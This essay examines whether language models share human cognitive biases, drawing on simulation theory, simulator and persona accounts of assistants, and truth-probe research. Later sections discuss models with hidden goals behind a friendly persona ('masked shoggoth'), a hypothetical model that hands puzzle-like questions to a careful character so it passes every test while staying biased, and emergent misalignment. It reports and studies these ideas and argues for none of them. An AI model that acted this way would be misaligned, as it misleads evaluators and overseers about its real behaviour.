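Simulationists expect these egocentric errors, because to simulate someone in a different state you have to suppress your own, which takes effort and often fails. On this view, the buyers ran the right process but still had a buyer's attitude to the mug, because imagining that you own a mug does not make you as reluctant to part with it as an owner is. The last experiment by Van Boven and colleagues supports this. All 54 students bid for someone else's mug, and 29 of them had just received a mug of their own. These new owners bid $6.24 on average, while the rest bid $5.36. The new owners also said they would want more for a mug if they were selling, $5.91 compared with $5.06 for the rest.

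Giving predictors a mug puts them in the same situation as the owners they are trying to predict. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, call this actual-situation simulation and accept that it works, as when someone predicts a colleague's answer to 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum. They doubt only that pretend beliefs and desires can drive the same mental processes as well as real ones do, and the mug studies give some reason for that doubt. Even being in the right state is not always enough. Kurt and Inman (2013), in *Mispredicting Others' Valuations*, found that owners underestimate what other owners will ask, and that buyers overestimate what other buyers will offer by more than 20 percent.

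Heal responds by limiting the theory's scope. She holds that we simulate only rational connections between thoughts, such as the step from wanting sushi and knowing which restaurant delivers it to deciding to call. To predict how a drug will affect someone's mood, we need information about the drug, because the effect isn't a step in reasoning that we could simulate. If biases are more like the drug's effect, our failures to predict them don't count against her view. But she would then agree with the theory-theorists that we predict irrational behaviour from knowledge about people.

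Both sides have since softened their positions. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, Nichols and Stich concede that their test was too coarse to judge every kind of simulation, though they still think simulationists need to explain the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now accept that people use both methods, though the evidence doesn't show in what proportion. Human predictors, at least, don't need to run a biased process to predict one. Anyone who has read Langer's results can predict the $8.67 without feeling any attachment to a lottery ticket, and people who have the bias often fail to predict its effect.

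### Three ways to capture a bias

Suppose a system has to predict whether a person will take a coin flip that wins them $110 or loses them $100. The system could rely on stored regularities, an explicit model of the bias, or a working copy of the biased process.

A system with stored regularities has recorded what people do in similar cases. It might have learned that most people turn down a 50-50 bet unless the prize is about twice the stake. Using this rule takes little computation and gives accurate predictions for familiar bets. The rule would be little help if someone presented the same bet in terms of total wealth, which made people more willing to gamble in Kahneman's informal trials.

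An explicit model represents how losses enter the decision. Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of risky choice, also adjusts for the size of the sums and for the way people treat probabilities, but a simplified version needs only the loss weight of 2.25:

0.5 × 110 − 2.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 55 − 112.5 = −57.5

The result is negative, so the system predicts that the person will refuse. To judge the bet for itself, it can run the same calculation with a loss weight of 1:

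0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 55 − 50 = +5

A short program can predict people's choices and calculate a bet's average value using a single routine with an adjustable loss weight. It can report that most people will refuse a bet that gains $5 on average without contradicting itself, because the refusal describes people and the average gain describes the bet. The forecast doesn't depend on the exact loss weight, since anyone with a weight above 1.1 can be expected to refuse. To give the calibrated probability needed to minimize log loss, the program would need to know what share of people have a weight above 1.1.

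Human forecasters may do worse than the formula here. Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A fundamental prediction error*, found that people expect others to be more willing to take risks than they themselves are, even when they are paid for accurate predictions. The error disappeared when the other person was vivid rather than an abstract stranger.

A working copy of a bias has the bias rather than describing it. The prospect of losing $100 would trigger something like dread in the system, this would weigh against the bet as it does in a person, and the system would predict that the person will refuse. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) imagines predicting how other people's hearts will respond to climbing stairs by disconnecting her own heart and simulating the climb for it, then remarks that it might be safer to carry a spare. A system could likewise keep a spare loss-averse process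 just for forecasting people, or it could use the process by which it makes its own decisions. Only the second option requires the system to be loss-averse itself.

As with the forecasts about Linda, a correct prediction may not show which method a system uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary person, Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who pictures a yellow banana by calculating from her detailed knowledge of human vision. Everyone else pictures it by reusing the visual system they see with, but the resulting images could be the same.

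### Containing a process and reasoning with it

The view that a good predictor must share our biases is partly right, because a predictor that forecasts a bias perfectly, for every bet and every wording, must contain something that produces the same outputs from the same inputs as the bias. That could be a formula, a second mind or an impossibly large table. Heal makes a similar point about her heart. If its parts affect her forecasts as the statements of a correct theory would, then by a standard definition of tacit knowledge she knows a theory of hearts.

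A predictor that contains a biased process doesn't necessarily reason with it. Nichols and colleagues mention computer models of forest fires, which run on equations for wind, moisture and the density of trees. Such a model contains a process that spreads as fire does, without burning anything. The analogy is a little weak, though, because computing an inference may well be a kind of inference.

Nichols and colleagues give a better example. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and he has just learned that Maria is Italian. On the simulationist account, you predict whether he will think Maria likes pasta by applying your own reasoning to his two beliefs. You conclude that she does, but you attribute that conclusion to Sven without coming to believe it yourself. So even a predictor that uses its own reasoning to simulate someone else's can run an inference without accepting the result.

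Whether a conclusion is the system's own depends on how the system uses it. The coin-flip program adopts loss aversion if it uses the −57.5 to decide its own bets or to advise someone who wants to know what the bet is worth. If it uses the number only to forecast refusals, it models the bias. A system that uses its own decision-making to predict loss-averse people does run a biased process, and in that sense its reasoning is biased however it uses the result. But that doesn't necessarily make its conclusions biased, and the conclusions are what a user who asks for advice will receive.

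Heal also proposes a more ambitious version of simulation theory, in which thinking about someone's thought always uses the same skills as thinking about its subject. On this view, I have to reason about bank rates to follow your reasoning about them. This seems half right for the Linda problem. To predict what students will say, a predictor has to judge how much Linda resembles a feminist, which takes the same skill the students use. But the students go wrong only when they give that resemblance as the answer to a question about probability, and a predictor can know they do this without doing it itself. It might share nearly all of the students' process except the faulty step.

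### Why a limited predictor might share

The coin-flip program could easily store a second loss weight, but a system that has to predict everything people write has limited capacity and many regularities to fit into it, so using one process for several jobs saves room. Simulationists have always emphasized this saving, arguing that a mind that can already make decisions doesn't need to store a theory of decision-making as well. Nichols and colleagues doubt that people predict behaviour this way, but they acknowledge that existing traits often gain new uses through evolution. The black heron, for example, uses its wings to shade the water when it fishes.

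People would use their own decision-making to predict others, because we have our own decisions to make before we predict anyone else's. A base model would do the reverse. Training builds whatever machinery helps it predict human writers, and if it later has to answer on its own account, it may reuse that machinery because it has no other. Its own judgement would then be biased too, even though prediction never required it to share the biases. This is a conjecture. The philosophers in the dispute were writing about people, and we would need evidence from inside a given model to tell whether it works this way.

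A system might also share some human biases because they are sensible. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use the term resource rationality for the idea that we should judge a mind by how well it uses its limited time and computing power. Anchoring could be an example. Suppose an estimate starts at an anchor 32 points from the best answer, each round of thought halves the remaining distance, and each round carries a penalty equal to 3 points of error. Three rounds leave an error of 4 and add a penalty of 9, for a total of 13. Two rounds total 8 + 6 = 14, and four total 2 + 12 = 14. The best policy is to stop after three rounds, when the estimate is still 4 points too close to the anchor. A machine with the same penalties should stop there too, even if it had never read human text.

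The argument that biases save effort covers fewer biases than it may seem to. It explains why an estimate stays near its starting point, but not why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Loss aversion saves no effort, since multiplying by 2.25 is no easier than multiplying by 1. It may have protected creatures that a large loss could ruin, but a program that gives advice faces no such risk. The effort a task takes also differs between people and machines. A computer can check with almost no effort that a conjunction is no more probable than its parts, so a shortcut that is sensible for a hurried student may be pointless for a computer.

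Limited capacity is therefore a good reason to expect shared machinery, but a weaker reason to expect shared conclusions. The coin-flip program shares nearly everything between its two tasks, and modelling loss aversion differs from adopting it by only one number. Whether a trained system keeps a second value for that number depends on how much the second value improves its predictions.

### Text that would force the two apart

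If the training text contained only gamblers' decisions, a second loss weight would not improve the system's predictions. The system would predict refusals with a weight of 2.25 and would not need to learn that the bet gains $5 on average. But suppose the text also included the records of a betting club whose members accepted the same bet 1,000 times, for an expected total gain of $5,000. A system that used the loss-weighted value to forecast winnings would predict a loss of $57,500, and its log loss on the club's accounts would be very high. A system that used only the ordinary average would get the accounts roughly right but the refusals wrong. To predict both, a system has to compute two different answers from the same description of a bet and use the surrounding words to tell which answer comes next.

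Plenty of ordinary writing contains both an error and the fact, close enough together that a predictor does worse if it confuses them. A marked exam contains a pupil's wrong answer and then the teacher's correction. A psychology paper reports what the subjects said about Linda and explains why they were mistaken. A newspaper prints its readers' guesses one week and the measured figure the next. Confusing the error with the fact does not make predictions worse on text in which everybody makes the same mistake and nothing exposes it.

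Preferences are harder to separate than beliefs. The club's accounts can correct an estimate of winnings, but they can't show how much a person ought to mind losing $100. Philosophers and economists write about how people should choose, and a model can learn to predict that writing too, but it learns it as one more thing that some writers say.

A model can learn from a mixture of texts that a nervous gambler will refuse the bet and that the accounts will show a profit. But even the most helpful mixture doesn't determine which of the two the model will draw on when a user describes the bet and asks whether to take it.

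## Is it the model or the character that is biased?

When a user describes the bet and asks whether to take it, the answer comes in the voice of some character, such as a nervous gambler, a statistics teacher or a polite assistant. Since 2022 several researchers have argued that beliefs, preferences and errors belong to such characters and not to the system that produces them. If they are right, it may be a mistake to call a model biased because one of its characters is. These researchers disagree about what else there is to the system besides its characters, and about whether that part reasons.

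### A sum over possible writers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the fact that people with different beliefs and aims wrote the training text. A model sees only their words, but it predicts better if it can infer from the opening lines what sort of person is writing. In the notation of probability, the idea is

p(u | c) = Σ_z p(u | c, z) p(z | c)

Here c is the text so far, u is a possible continuation and z is a possible writer. The factor p(u | c, z) is the probability that z would continue c with u. The weight p(z | c) is the probability, given c, that z is the writer. A bias can be present in p(u | c, z) for one writer and absent for another.

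Suppose that only two kinds of writer could have answered a Linda question in some document. Undergraduates commit the conjunction fallacy 85 percent of the time and textbook authors 1 percent. If the text so far makes an undergraduate four times as likely as a textbook author, the probability of the fallacious answer is

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.682

If the answer stands under the heading "Solutions", a textbook author might be 19 times as likely as an undergraduate:

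0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.052

The probability falls from 68 percent to 5 percent, although the model's knowledge of undergraduates has not changed. A model can therefore stop giving a biased answer without losing anything it has learned about biased people.

The answer then changes the weight on each kind of writer. In the document without the heading, a fallacious answer raises the probability that the writer is an undergraduate from 80 percent to over 99, and a correct one lowers it to about 38. A model that works this way will predict that a writer who gave one fallacious answer will give another. The model's own answers have the same effect, so one biased answer early in a conversation makes further ones more likely.

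The formula holds for any probability distribution and any way of sorting writers, so it can't show that a model sorts writers. Andreas looked for evidence in a toy case. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 short articles without labeling their authors and trained a small neural network to predict them. About a third of the articles the network generated matched each kind of author. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for authors who believe only the first set, it produced their statements 89 percent of the time.

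Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model as a whole to have a belief about any given statement, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs. This follows for the toy encyclopedia, where nothing makes either set of statements truer than the other. It follows less clearly for real text, where representing both the facts and people's errors helps a model predict, as with the betting club's accounts. Researchers look for such representations with truth probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. One of Andreas's own examples suggests that a model can represent both. He had a version of GPT-3 continue a story in which Pat, who has never seen the demonstration, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. In the continuation, Pat expects the ball to land first, and the narrator adds that this is incorrect and explains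 why.

Andreas also describes an experiment in which a model's error rate depended on the writer it was prompted to imitate. The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so some of the errors came from the choice of writer and not from ignorance. With the professor prompt, the model still got 42 percent wrong, which Andreas attributes partly to gaps in what it knows.

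### Characters without a player

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, proposed calling these models simulators and the characters they produce simulacra. On this view a base model is to its characters roughly what the laws of physics are to people. The same laws govern the student who gets the Linda problem wrong and the student who gets it right, so we don't attribute the first student's mistake about probability to a bias in the laws. A better simulator does not have to produce more sensible characters, because its ability sets only an upper limit on how well they can reason.

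Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, build on this proposal. They find the comparison with an actor misleading, because an actor studies a part in advance, whereas a model starts with a spread of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot in the same role only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the chatbot generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. There was never a particular object. (A chatbot that first writes the object down in hidden notes avoids this, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, and many current assistants do write such notes.)

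A base model may have no attitude to losses of its own. In one run its character turns down a bet, and in a second run from the same opening the character takes it. Both are consistent with the text so far, and on this view neither shows what the model "really" thinks. Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". If that is right, the question of whether a base model is biased when it speaks for itself doesn't arise, because it never speaks for itself.

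The positions of Andreas and of Shanahan and colleagues differ more than they first appear to. Andreas claims that the model internally represents the writer's beliefs and aims, at least in part, and that those representations affect what it writes. Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing behaviour without treating the system as a person, and they take no position on whether a model represents its characters explicitly.

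This modesty matters for the most common objection to the simulator view, which is that a predictor need not run anything that resembles a person. For example, if a list gives the product of two primes before the primes, a model has to factor the product to continue the list. Stepping through the writer's thoughts would not help, because the writer started from the primes. Critics add that even people who play a part do much that isn't simulation. For instance, they read up on the period, or solve a problem in their own way and then work out how the character might have solved it.

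Defenders reply that "simulation" refers to the text and not to the model's internal workings. Each new word is one step, the model supplies the rule that leads from one step to the next, and the character exists in the resulting text. That seems to be the right reading, and it saves the view, but the view then bears mainly on whose conclusions a model's words express and hardly at all on how the model produces them. If it makes no claim about internal workings, we can't use it to determine whether a model that plays a student in the Linda experiment substitutes resemblance for probability, as the student does, or gets the same answer in some other way.

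### A character that stays

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, and they warned that reinforcement learning might start to break down the distinction between simulator and simulacra. Marks and colleagues argue that the distinction largely survives. According to their persona selection model, a base model can produce many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, by making some versions of it more probable than others. The result is still a character, so we can sensibly discuss its goals and beliefs, as we can Hamlet's, whatever we think about those of the system that produces it.

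Part of the evidence for the persona selection model is that assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No developer would deliberately teach this. If the Assistant gets these human traits from the people in the training text, it may also get their sense of how much a loss hurts, though it has no money to lose. That last step is a guess, but a natural one under the persona selection model.

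*Where is the Mind?*, a 2026 paper on what should count as an individual in such systems, contrasts a simulator that produces many short-lived characters with a post-trained model. The simulator contains no obvious candidate for a mind. In the post-trained model, the paper argues, the Assistant is a privileged persona with a fairly stable set of traits, and there is evidence that dedicated mechanisms support it. If that is right, the Assistant can have a bias that persists across conversations, much as a person can.

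Other characters also affect what a model writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports a test on 145,090 posts and comments that several models wrote as simulated people. A classifier correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a text 32.6 percent of the time, against 2.3 percent by chance. Within the output of Google's Gemma it was right 50.8 percent of the time, while the personas voiced by Qwen, a Chinese model, were the hardest to tell apart. So the text depends on both the character and the model that plays it. However, the test can't show that the personas differ in judgement, because the classifier may recognise them by topic, such as a gardener who mentions tomatoes.

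The persona account also raises the question of whether a model can adopt a bias at all, since it treats every answer as a portrayal, and portraying a biased person doesn't count as adopting a bias. A model can still adopt one, because developers try to make the Assistant accurate and don't describe it as a biased person. When the Assistant nevertheless rates "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", the bias has shaped an answer that was supposed to be free of it, and knowing that a character gave the answer doesn't help a user who relies on it.

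### Whose mistake is it?

Even if a character says everything a model says, some of the mistakes are not the character's. Marks and colleagues consider a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too. The author may also have been unable to write a character who knew more. Or the number may have nothing to do with the character, because the author is using the digits in the book to send a coded message. Only the coded message would count against the view that the author was trying to portray someone.

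In a language model, the author is the system that produces the text. When it plays a student who commits the conjunction fallacy, the error is the character's. But suppose an assistant says that France are the football world champions because its training text ended before Argentina won in 2022. Then the error comes from the author. Shanahan and colleagues describe the assistant in this example as playing someone who tries to tell the truth from the standpoint of 2018. The character wasn't written to be ignorant, but the system can't give it a fact that the system lacks.

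Some models that could do advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 above 9.9. A child new to decimals might make the same error because 11 is larger than 9, but nothing in the conversation suggests that the model should portray a child, and a character who knows calculus well would not make that mistake. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the underlying system, which attempts to produce a competent character but fails. The error is neither a human bias that the Assistant has inherited nor a portrayal of one.

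Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a stranger reply when someone asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its preliminary reasoning, then answered "No", restated the sum, said it was correct and apologised. Marks and colleagues think the model had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because these are so often tricks. The lean towards "no" is systematic, like a cognitive bias, but people don't have it.

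Changing the character helps to separate the cases:

| Wrong statement | Likely source | What should happen if the situation changes |
|---|---|---|
| A student says that Linda is more probably a feminist bank teller | The character | A statistician in the same story gets it right |
| An assistant says that France are still world champions | The author, whose information is out of date | A sports reporter makes the same mistake |
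| A car dealer lies about a car's age | The character, on purpose | A buyer who already knows the age hears the truth |
| An assistant says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 | Probably the author | A mathematician makes the same mistake |

The car dealer example comes from Shanahan and colleagues, who also suggest generating an answer many times. An invented answer should change each time, while an error made "in good faith" should stay much the same. For these biases, repetition is less useful than changing the character, since a typical student and a misinformed assistant may both give consistent answers.

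Changing the character isn't a clean test either. A prompt that introduces a statistician may also lead the system to reason more carefully, which would remove an error of the system's own and make it look like the character's. The result that matters most in practice, a biased answer from the Assistant itself, also fits both explanations. The system may be able to apply the conjunction rule but portray the Assistant as someone with ordinary human judgement, or it may be unable to do better whichever character is speaking. A different description of the Assistant could fix the error only in the first case.

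### What is behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and they describe a range of possible answers. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that internet drawings show holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, and only the Assistant has goals.

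If there is a shoggoth, then something behind the character draws conclusions and acts on them. Its view about Linda could differ from the Assistant's, and the Assistant's answers would be poor evidence of that view, because the shoggoth would be playing a character when it gave them. There would also be little reason to expect the shoggoth to have human biases. It might have none of them, or have others that psychologists have not catalogued.

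The operating-system view allows that something behind the character reasons, but denies that it has agency, by which Marks and colleagues roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of one's actions and acting so as to get what one prefers. An engine without preferences may still have to do a great deal of inference. To write the lines of a statistician who solves a new problem, it must somehow work out the solution. That inference can be good or bad, but on this view there is no one behind the character who accepts its results. The engine may compute both the correct answer and the popular one, and use either to continue the text, without holding either as its own opinion.

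Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility between these extremes, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. They imagine a model that can play two characters, Alice, who is well informed up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to hand questions about them to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. A model might likewise give anything that looks like a probability puzzle to a careful statistician and leave casual advice to a character with ordinary human judgement. It would then pass every test that uses puzzles, even though none of its characters had become less biased.

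One experiment by Marks and colleagues bears directly on whether the model is biased apart from the character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, the kind of task the model prefers. Tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off after "it came up", and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides swapped, the model still favored the side assigned to the preferred task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave each side about 50 percent.

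In a person, this would be wishful thinking. It is also bad prediction. If the coin is fair and the user reports it truthfully, these probabilities have an expected log loss of 2.37 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of one half each. The sentence was the user's, so post-training had evidently changed how the system continues text even outside the Assistant's lines. That rules out the strictest version of the operating-system view, on which a finished assistant is still purely a predictor. It doesn't establish that there is a shoggoth. The system may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, it may have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other speakers.

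Other behaviour counts against a strong shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it apparently treated the request as part of a programming notebook file and continued the file. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models typically behave like base models in such cases and show no sign of pursuing goals. A hidden agent could be waiting to act, but that explanation would fit any behaviour.

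When a model plays another character, it may be portraying the Assistant playing that character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares a Gemma model's features (internal patterns of activity to which researchers can attach a meaning) when it answers as the Assistant and when it plays someone else. A feature labelled "overeager assistant" was active 82.5 percent of the time for the Assistant and 16.8 percent for a character called Jane. A feature labelled "being AI/LLM" fell much less, from 94.9 percent for the Assistant to 77.3 percent for Jane, though it was active 47 percent of the time for another character, Poppy. The labels are the researchers' interpretations, and an active feature is not an agent. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model were portraying an AI that plays Jane, rather than portraying Jane directly.

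This would matter for predictions of human error. Someone who asks a post-trained assistant to answer as a typical undergraduate might get the Assistant's idea of an undergraduate, which keeps some of the Assistant's good sense. This may partly explain why post-trained models predicted more rational play than people showed in the games that Shapira and colleagues studied, though nobody has shown that the two findings are connected.

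### Will longer training wear the character away?

Marks and colleagues, who are proponents of the persona account, raise a further doubt about it. A system learns to produce personas in pre-training, so they worry that assistants with longer and more intensive post-training will be less like any persona. Programs that learned chess and Go purely from rewards, with no human games to copy, pursue a goal without portraying anyone. Enough training of that kind might give a language model ways of reasoning that it never learned from a writer, which might lead to errors that no writer makes. Developers substantially increased the scale of post-training during 2025. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account did not become a worse guide over that year, but they had not measured this.

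Some critics think the simulator view already fits badly where developers have put a lot of work into an assistant's character. They argue that as training goes on, it makes less and less sense to separate the Assistant from the model. A system with only one character can itself be biased, so it would again make sense to ask simply whether the model is biased, a question the simulator view set aside.

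Others object that the account is too flexible, because it counts human-like mistakes as support and blames any other mistake on the limitations of the author, which is the model. This objection is partly right. The distinction between author and character is sound, but anyone who uses it needs to say in advance which errors should disappear when the character changes, or it could be used to explain any error.

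A fairer test starts from the claim that the base model already contains the ingredients of the post-trained model's persona. On that basis, *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines how much of a post-trained model's behaviour can be understood by questioning the base model. In one case, an assistant with a secret instruction to love owls has to write out long sequences of numbers. Researchers could study cognitive biases in the same way by giving a base model a description of the Assistant, recording which biases it predicts for that character, and then looking for them in the post-trained model. Biases that the base model predicted would probably belong to the character, and any others would need another explanation.

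## Does a model that voices an error still represent the right answer?

When a model writes dialogue for a student who gets the Linda problem wrong, it may have worked out the right answer without using it, or it may never have worked it out. The text is the same either way, so to tell these cases apart, researchers examine the numbers the model computes to predict the next word. Nearly all of this work concerns false statements of fact, which are easier to study than biased reasoning.

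### How a truth probe works

A language model is a stack of layers. For each word of a text, every layer adjusts a long list of numbers and passes it on. The model converts the last layer's list into probabilities for the next word. A truth probe uses one of these lists, called activations, to estimate whether the statement the model has just processed is true.

To train a probe, researchers feed the model hundreds of statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and "Paris is the capital city of Germany". They record the activations h at the end of each statement in one chosen layer, then look for weights w and a constant b that make the score

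s = w · h + b

high for true statements and low for false ones. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its own weight and adding up the results. The usual method, logistic regression, turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks weights that give a low log loss on the true and false labels. The language model itself doesn't change. To read the probe, researchers feed the model a new statement and compute s.

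Researchers often grade a probe by the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A high grade on ordinary text is weak evidence that the probe detects truth, because the true answer is usually also the one the model is about to give, and the probe may have learned to detect either one. A better test is to train the probe on cases where the two answers match, then apply it to cases where the model gives a wrong answer.

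### Mistakes copied from examples

Some of the early evidence came from a method that needs no trained probe. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with up to 40 worked examples before each question. The examples in a prompt were either all labeled correctly or all labeled wrongly in a consistent way, for instance with every positive sentence labeled negative. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 wrong examples than after 40 right ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label taught by the examples about twice as often as it did without examples, so it was not simply confused.

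To find out where the error arises, the researchers applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to earlier layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between the 13th and 14th layers on nearly every task. After this critical layer, accuracy rose if the examples were right and fell if they were wrong. All 11 models gave better answers to misleading prompts when the researchers stopped them early.

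The researchers traced part of the fall in accuracy to attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. Some heads in the later layers attend to examples that resemble the current item and raise the probability of those examples' labels. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1 percent of the total, closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with right examples and prompts with wrong ones, averaged over 14 datasets. It barely affected accuracy after right examples. Removing five random heads did almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the five heads using a toy task, sorting words into plants, sports and animals, so the heads seem to copy labels whatever the subject.

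This is better evidence than a probe alone can give, because it identifies a cause of the error and removes it. But in GPT-J, switching off every layer after the 16th closed less than half the gap, raising accuracy on misleading prompts from 37 to 48 percent, compared with 66 percent after correct examples. In GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, switching off the late layers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The logit lens also shows only that a better answer came before the wrong one, and the later layers may have overwritten it.

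### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that gives a wrong answer still represents the right one. They fine-tuned eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 question sets separately, which made 96 models. Every question mentioned either Alice or Bob, and they trained the models to answer correctly for Alice and follow a false rule for Bob. For example, Bob's rule for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere is to check whether it lies east of Greenwich. His rule for whether one sentence contradicts another is to look for words such as "not" and "never".

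The test required systematic errors because random ones would only teach a model to be unsure. If Bob always gave the opposite of the right answer, a model would have to work out the right answer to reverse it, so finding that answer represented in the model would be unsurprising. A false rule usually lets the model produce Bob's answer without working out the right one. Most of Bob's rules also replace the question asked with an easier one, which resembles attribute substitution, Kahneman's explanation of the conjunction fallacy.

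Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on questions that mentioned Alice, then read them on questions that mentioned Bob. A probe that had learned to detect the model's coming answer would now follow Bob's rule. In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. The researchers measured this as

share recovered = (probe's grade − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the grade of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the grade of a probe trained and tested on Alice's. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was then 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe's grade was 0.79, about 75 percent of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

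One of Bob's rules accepts a sum if its first digit is exactly one too high, which requires knowing the correct total. This doesn't explain the result, because on the harder test the best method recovered 92 percent of the gap for hemispheres, where the false rule doesn't need the right answer, compared with 81 percent for addition. Probes in later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the correct ones, which fits the finding by Halawi and colleagues that copied errors displace correct answers in late layers.

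The experiment's main weakness is that the same training also rewarded each model for giving Alice's correct answers. Each model therefore still had to be able to find the truth, like a system that must predict both a nervous gambler's refusals and a betting club's accounts. The experiment shows that a model can keep representing the right answer in contexts where it doesn't need it, but not that a model would do so if training had never required it.

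### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come closest to testing the kind of portrayal at issue here. They used 15 historical personas, of which ten were real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they generated 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since all 240 are false, truth can't explain any difference between the two sets in how role-play changes a probe's scores.

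The researchers changed the models' character in five ways. They described the persona in the prompt, or filled the prompt with up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life. They fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model first to give in-character replies instead of its usual ones, and then to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples (here, harmful medical advice) makes a model behave badly in general.

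Most of the portrayals were convincing. Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two main models, always identified itself as the persona when the prompt described one, and did so 98 percent of the time after fine-tuning. It did so about half the time when the prompt contained 32 biographical answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe's readings so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also tested how firmly a model held to a false claim by placing the claim in the model's earlier reply and then writing, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

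| Training | Shift in truth reading | Claims defended when challenged | Answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on role-play | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts in this table measure different things. For role-play fine-tuning, the figure is the change for falsehoods the persona would have believed. For Open Character Training, it is how much further those falsehoods moved towards the true end than the ones the persona would have rejected. For emergent misalignment, it is the change for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Plain factual falsehoods moved by only 0.01 in that model, so it still separated true statements from false ones in general. Yet it defended all kinds of false claims at high rates, even harmless ones, which suggests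 that some of its 56 percent comes from a general tendency to stand by its claims.

The fine-tuned role-players look much like Yudkowsky's actress. They asserted that the aether exists, usually backed down when someone doubted it, and showed little sign of representing it as true. They often retracted the claim while staying in character, so they weren't just dropping the role under pressure. They defended their statements 65 percent of the time when the statements were true and the persona would have accepted them, and 0.5 percent of the time when the statements were false and the persona would have rejected them.

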